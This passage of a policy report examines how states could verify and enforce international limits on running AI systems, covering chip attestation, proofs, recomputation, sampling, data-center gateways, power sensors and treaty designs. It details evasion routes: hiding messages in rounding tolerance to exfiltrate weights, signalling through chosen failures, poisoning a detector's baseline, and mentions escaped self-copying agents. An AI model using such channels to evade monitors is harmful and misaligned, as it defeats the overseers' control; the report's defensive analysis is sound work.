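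Attestation fails if someone extracts the key or exploits a flaw in the chip, because a forged record then looks genuine. Baker and colleagues write that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made. Even if attestation of inference is ready in the two to three years Ansari estimates, rival states may not be able to rely on it by then.

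A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check which model produced an answer without trusting the chip. The operator first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of model A's weights. For each answer, it then produces a proof that those weights turn the prompt into that answer, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so proving every answer at a large site is impractical. Proofs have become much faster, but they require exactly reproducible arithmetic, as Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. Ansari expects them later than attestation. Even a valid proof covers only one answer, so the operator could still be using model B for others.

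Recomputation is a simpler method, in which a trusted machine repeats a sample of the logged work and compares the results. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster of computers that the verifier supplies and runs for this purpose. The operator's guards control the cables and exits so that little more than a pass or fail result leaves the building.

The difficulty is rounding. Chips round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore describes a check that accepts any result within a set tolerance. But an operator could use the tolerance to hide messages in ordinary answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the possible leak at about 0.1 bits per token, even with careful rechecking. In the worst case, a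 site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could send out

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Cankaya's prototype suggests that verifiers may not need to allow for numerical differences between runs. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, number format and division of work among chips, and when the chip processed the same number of requests together. Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes constantly, so the operator would have to log just one more integer at each step. Some compressed models were exceptions because their software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

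Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the results of several types of Nvidia chip, so the verifier would not need to own those chips. The tests used a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the real ones, so this method would be practical only for checking a few samples.

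### How many items to recheck

If a fraction f of the logged work is false and the verifier rechecks n randomly chosen items, the probability of finding at least one false item is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With 1% of the log false, 300 rechecks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of the log that is false | Rechecks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

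The size of the log makes almost no difference, so 300 rechecks work about as well for a billion entries as for a million. The operator must hand over a hash of every entry before the verifier chooses the sample, so that it cannot correct false entries afterwards. The formula also assumes that a recheck always exposes a false entry.

The same arithmetic applies to chips. If a state had secretly moved 10,000 of its million registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing.

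Sampling works well for detecting widespread cheating but is unlikely to catch a single dangerous act. If one false entry in a log of a billion requests conceals a cyberattack, 300 rechecks have a 3 in 10 million chance of finding it. And if the operator runs another model without logging it, every entry in the log may be true, and no number of rechecks will reveal the omission.

### Work left out of the log

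Cankaya and colleagues propose detecting unlogged work when its results leave the data center. A gateway on every cable connecting the data center to the outside world would hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The verifier could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which would be checked on a secured machine. The operator would then have to keep the results of secret work inside the data center or leave a hash it couldn't explain.

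Nobody has built the gateway yet, though its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The gateway could not stop very small leaks. For example, an operator could disguise a signal as hardware failures by choosing the word at which each answer breaks off. At the normal rate of about 96 failures a day and 13 bits per failure, this would carry roughly 1,250 bits a day, which is enough for a password but far too little to export a model. The design also does not limit incoming hidden messages, so a secret agent inside could still receive instructions.

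Power use can also reveal unlogged work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), Kimpson used a sensor to measure the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it was idle and while it ran declared inference, then fitted a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training ran in between declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of cheating. Earlier detectors trained on such examples did well on most kinds of cheating, but one caught only 43% of a kind it had not seen before.

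The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run and raised no alarm that revealed the problem. A verifier would have to watch the recording closely and later test the detector with cheating as hard to spot as that run.

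The method is also far from ready for a whole data center. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation. The hidden AI work in Kimpson's study consisted only of training, on a small model with 168 million parameters. It is still unknown whether such a sensor can tell model B's inference from model A's, which inspectors would need to do to enforce a ban on running model B.

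### Why inference is harder to verify than training

Every check has a margin of error, and inference is much easier to hide within that margin than a large training run. If a verifier can account for 99% of the work at the site with 100,000 chips, the other 1% is as much work as a thousand chips can do. A training run that occupied the whole site for a month would take a thousand chips more than eight years, but by the earlier calculation, they could run 40,000 agents at once.

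Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. They acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale. A single server holding such a model is also too small for satellites to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to enforce international AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards.

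Inference is also more varied than a training run, which is one long job. A commercial site may serve many models to customers whose demand changes from minute to minute. Kimpson's detector flagged prompt reading as suspicious when its reference data covered only answer writing, although both are normal parts of inference. An operator with many models would have to record permitted examples of each, and Kimpson has not tested how the workload would grow.

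Privacy also makes inference harder to verify. To recompute an answer, the verifier's machine needs the original prompt, so the operator would have to keep prompts, even from customers with zero-retention terms, for as long as the agreement allowed challenges. A secured cluster can stop inspectors from reading the prompts, but the operator's archive could still leak.

### How concentrated AI computing is

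Verification is easier when a few states and companies own most of the chips. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. An agreement between the two would therefore have covered about 90% of it. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

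Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American lead over China in total computing power at roughly seven to one.

Inspectors who counted only buildings and megawatts would greatly overestimate China's AI capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all data centers at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of little more than two to one. Other published estimates of Chinese data-center capacity differ from one another by a factor of 15.

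A chip's location does not show who is using it, either. Chinese users will have remote access to foreign computing power equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Checking what China runs would therefore also mean checking cloud companies in other countries.

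The gap between the largest sites will probably last for at least a few years. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, less than twice its present capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

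But one of the causes is weakening. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. A change in export policy could weaken it faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research calls chip monitoring very promising because the supply chain is brittle, but much less promising if the chain expands before governments act.

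Even a lasting gap would help less with inference than with training. At the earlier figure of 40 agents per chip, Horinger could run up to 3.2 million agents, although it has only a fourteenth of Colossus 2's computing power. As chips multiply and models need less computation for the same ability, smaller sites will matter more. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent any particular capability from spreading. They see its role as overseeing the newest models long enough for states to prepare defences.

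## Proposals for international control and its enforcement

Inspectors can report that a state is running a forbidden model, but someone else has to make the state stop. Several groups have published plans for international control. Most of these plans focus on preventing new models and give much less attention to those already in use.

### Seven designs

The most detailed plan comes from researchers at MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. MIRI also has a looser plan called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments would build the technical and legal means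 to shut down dangerous AI systems and projects, and could decide later whether to use them.

The Compute Pause Button of Al Ramiah and colleagues would block training runs above a set amount of computation. In *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would also cap training and would limit how fast a finished system may compute.

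The other three designs set no fixed limit on computation. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. One suggested red line would forbid building a system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries. The organisation's members could then refuse to trade in AI products with countries that fail. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each leading company, an agreement among democratic countries and their companies to limit the rate of progress, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far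 as possible.

| Design | What running systems must do | Who monitors | Who can order a halt | Violators and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Existing models may run, but clusters above 16 H100s must be at monitored sites | A joint technical body; American and Chinese intelligence | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes; almost no AI chips for outsiders |
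| Off Switch and Halt | Stay within reach of a shutdown | Whoever the agreement names | Governments, under the agreement | Left to the agreement |
| Compute Pause Button | Almost nothing | Chip registries and auditors | Regulators, or the chips automatically | Fines, seized chips, export bans |
| Aguirre's caps | Stay below a speed limit | National regulators, with data from chips | A licensing authority or a judge | Lost licences; strict and sometimes criminal liability |
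| AI Red Lines | Never cross an agreed line | An independent body | Left to the agreement | Left to the agreement |
| Jurisdictional certification | Meet international standards | National regulators, whom the international body checks | National regulators | Loss of certification and trade |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Follow the company's safety commitments | Evaluators inside the company | The company, until governments legislate | Left to later laws; chip export controls on China stay |

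Only Aguirre's plan sets a numerical limit for running systems. Off Switch and Halt covers them in principle, and a state could apply red lines or certification standards to a model in use. The Compute Pause Button is almost entirely about training, and Amodei's plan mainly slows the arrival of new capabilities. This matters because, as Barnett and colleagues explain, limits on training become less relevant once somebody has trained a dangerous system, and governments then have to restrict inference.

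Aguirre's speed limit is also very high, at 10^20 operations a second. An H100 chip performs just under 10^15 at its peak, so Huawei's whole Horinger campus could work as one system without reaching the limit. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages at OpenAI in July would together have needed about 1.2 × 10^16 operations a second, less than an eight-thousandth of the limit, if each had run on the 100-billion-parameter model of the earlier examples at 50 tokens a second. The limit is intended as a barrier to runaway superintelligence, and it makes sense for that purpose. For lesser dangers, Aguirre relies on licences that an authority can withhold, on court orders, and on making companies strictly liable for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once.

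### What the draft treaty would do

The MIRI researchers' treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site.

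The figure of 16 suits a limit on training, because sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But by the earlier calculation, the same chips could also run 640 agents without any inspector monitoring them.

Scher and colleagues accepted this because they judged that running the models of August 2025 could do little to bring superintelligence closer. They also write that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI development. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so by that standard the treaty probably now needs much stronger rules for running systems. If the technical body cannot verify what a declared site is doing, the treaty already requires the chips there to be switched off, and the body may also restrict their speed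 or connections.

The proposed treaty is weakest at handling a dispute between its two leading members, the United States and China. They would form the Executive Council, which decides only by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A state may still act alone under Article XII, starting with trade restrictions and using force only as a last resort. The Council reviews such action afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a verdict on its own action.

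The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their inspections, has a better rule. A member's request for a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's council vote against it. Even with this rule, governments may not use their right to inspect for decades if they fear starting a dispute.

### Chips, markets, sanctions and force

Control over chips is the mildest enforcement tool in the treaty. Members could keep buying AI chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the machines for making them. The threat is strongest against countries with no chip industry and weaker against China, which makes its own chips. Chip controls could also worsen the conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its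 nuclear facilities.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The controls preserve an American lead, but they give China no reason to cooperate if it is denied advanced chips either way. Washington would have to offer something else or make some of the restrictions conditional on China's cooperation.

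Certification would enforce the rules through access to markets. If a country lost its certificate, members could refuse to buy its AI products or sell it chips. This would be a serious threat to a small exporter, but a large economy would retaliate with tariffs, and the dispute could spread to trade unrelated to AI. The restrictions would also be hard to apply to goods that AI only helped to make, because a customs officer can't tell whether a chatbot scheduled the work at a furniture factory.

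Sanctions can fail even against a poor and isolated country. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed. Binding UN sanctions also need the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option for states that worry about withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently shut off the other's chips. This might deter cheating in quiet times, but it would be dangerous in a crisis, because each government would know that whoever used its switch first could keep its own AI while the other lost everything. Renewable licences that expire carry less of this risk, since a government that loses the use of its chips for a week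 can still negotiate to get it back.

As a last resort, Article XII would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, provided that the attacker publishes its reasons and stops when the threat is over. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but non-members would have made no such agreement. The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, and a strike on a data center in either country could start a nuclear war.

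Some strategists would rely on threats without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. MIRI objects that a state would have to notice a rival's project and disable it before it became dangerous, and that the sabotage could lead to war. Force is even less suited to stopping deployed systems, because bombing a training site may end a training run but a finished model can have copies elsewhere.

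### Nuclear inspectors and the money-laundering blacklist

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its record shows that rival states can tolerate foreign inspectors for decades, including at commercial plants.

AI chips are reasonably similar to nuclear material because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Model weights are different because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. An inspector who finds eight kilograms of plutonium missing knows that somebody may have enough for a bomb, but would find nothing missing after a model was copied. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons and concentrates its inspections on the others, whereas an AI treaty would have to bind the leading powers first. When the IAEA finds a violation,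 it reports to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a penalty.

One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It sets standards, checks whether each country enforces them and publishes a grey list and a blacklist of those that don't. The FATF can't impose fines, but banks and investors penalize listed countries by avoiding them or demanding more checks. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

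Private firms monitor a huge number of small transactions, national regulators supervise the firms, and an international body oversees the regulators. This structure resembles the supervision of deployed AI more closely than nuclear inspection does, and the certification plan borrows it.

But governments try to reduce money laundering without expecting to end it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A control layer that caught 1% of escaped agents would be nearly useless, since the others could keep copying themselves. The FATF's pressure also depends on the target's need for foreign banks. Isolating the United States or China would be much harder, and politics limits which countries the FATF lists, even among smaller powers. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the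 invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it.

### Who would hold the keys

If the United States and China each held one of two signing keys for chip licences, the chips could require either one signature or both. If one were enough, neither country could stop the other, and if both were needed, either could shut down the other's AI by withholding its signature.

Adding other countries as key holders creates a middle ground but shifts power to them. Five keys might be held by the United States, China, one ally of each and one neutral state, with any three able to issue a licence. The neutral state would decide whenever the two sides disagreed, so both would have strong reason to bribe, threaten or hack it. An international agency could hold the keys instead, but its governing board would need a voting rule, which would raise the same problem.

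The draft treaty doesn't let either power shut down the other's chips without its consent. The Executive Council may disable chips remotely when it can't verify compliance, but only by consensus, so China could block a shutdown of its own chips. However, inspectors from either country can refuse a medium-sized training run in the other.

Britain accepted a similar arrangement from 1959 to 1963, when it hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. But the two countries were close allies, and America had supplied the missiles. China would be giving its main rival a veto over machines that China already owns and increasingly makes itself. China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, to avoid depending on America's GPS, and it would probably treat foreign-controlled chips the same way.

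Both powers seem very unlikely to accept a general foreign veto over their running AI. A veto that covered only the newest and most capable models and exempted hospitals, banks and the armed forces is easier to imagine, but the military exemption would leave out some of the systems that worry other countries most. A more realistic arrangement is for each government to keep the power to shut down its own systems, promise to use it in defined emergencies, and let the others verify that it has done so. Other countries could not enforce that promise if a government broke it, but the arrangement would still have helped in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where nobody wanted the agents to continue.

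### Sovereignty, concentrated power and lost benefits

Smaller countries would have good reason to resent the draft treaty. Amendments take effect as soon as the United States and China agree, and other countries can only make recommendations. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then surrender its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face a military strike if it appeared to be building superintelligence.

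Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that an agreement needs the two countries that lead in AI. Their proposal also allows the Council to grow. If the danger is as large as they believe, it justifies strict limits on withdrawal, but not denying other members a vote on amendments. Fewer countries might join a treaty that denied them that vote.

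Control over AI would also concentrate power. The treaty would gather chips at known sites, monitor their use and track the researchers who could build superintelligence, and an authoritarian government could misuse all of this. The drafters argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. MIRI adds that the risk is lower if countries build the off switch together, before one of them has a decisive advantage. Both replies are fair for training, but runtime control needs separate safeguards, because a government that decides which models may run also influences what people can ask and read. Courts, published reasons and short time limits on each order would help in a democracy, but would do little for people in countries without independent courts.

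Voluntary plans concentrate power differently. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. A company in that position may well be sincere and still prefer rules that suit it. Amodei's answer is to bring in outside evaluators and, since November, to propose legislation for the whole industry.

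The treaty would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The treaty's supporters point out that existing models could continue to run and that the technical body could exempt medical AI, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe. That would preserve much of the value of today's AI, but the treaty would still limit new general-purpose models to less training than some leading models of 2025 received, possibly for decades. Anyone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will consider this far too great a loss. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. These estimates are guesses, though, and the tradeoff would be different for a limit on running systems, because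 it could be lifted as soon as an emergency was over.

### Stopping while others race

A country that restrains itself alone may only lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development, but an American law cannot stop a Chinese company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would also cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

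A company that slows down alone achieves even less. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled this as delaying the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats the race as a game in which each side gains by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. When such a game repeats, the threat of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose a state receives R a month while both sides hold back, T while it races in secret, and P once both are racing. If it values each month at a fraction d of the month before, and its rival takes n months to discover the cheating, then cheating doesn't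 pay as long as

d^n ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With invented values of 10 for T, 6 for R, 2 for P and 0.95 for d, the right-hand side is 0.5, and the rival has about 13 months to notice the cheating. This is why verification matters so much to these plans. But the formula assumes that discovery returns both sides to an ordinary race. If a secret lead of a few months gave the cheater a permanent advantage, retaliation would come too late to deter it. Dasdan also rates AI a harder case than past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions, though the ratings are one author's qualitative judgments.

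Anthropic instead argues that democracies must lead the AI race and should not squander their advantage in computing power by making it easier for China to catch up. If it is right about the dangers of authoritarian rule, this is a serious argument against any agreement that surrenders the lead. It is a weaker argument against shared emergency procedures, because a runaway agent in either country could attack both. National rules may also affect other countries. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later, partly because less capable American models would slow Chinese companies as well.

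### Where governments stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk but had announced no common limit on any AI system. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the countries would begin regular talks by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported a companion agreement to set up a line of communication about AI safety.

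The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation of AI, while Xi calls for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

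Chinese statements now express more alarm about AI. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. China's planning agency said in November that the country would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which would include the period when it is in use. But a government that sincerely wants AI under human control could still refuse to share that control with foreigners.

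Other governments have proposed more but have less power to achieve it. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Such alerts might have shortened the search for the source of the Hugging Face attack.

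On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Neither leader said in his announcement who could order a system to stop.

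In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also pressed for firmer measures, asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly proposes using the talks to define urgent safety concerns and arrange the sharing of research.

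These would be early steps on the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. The route begins with joint declarations and secure channels between officials. Later, the two countries would confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they run on, and give notice before very large deployments. Giving notice would be the first international duty that covers systems in use, but it would not give either country the right to stop one.
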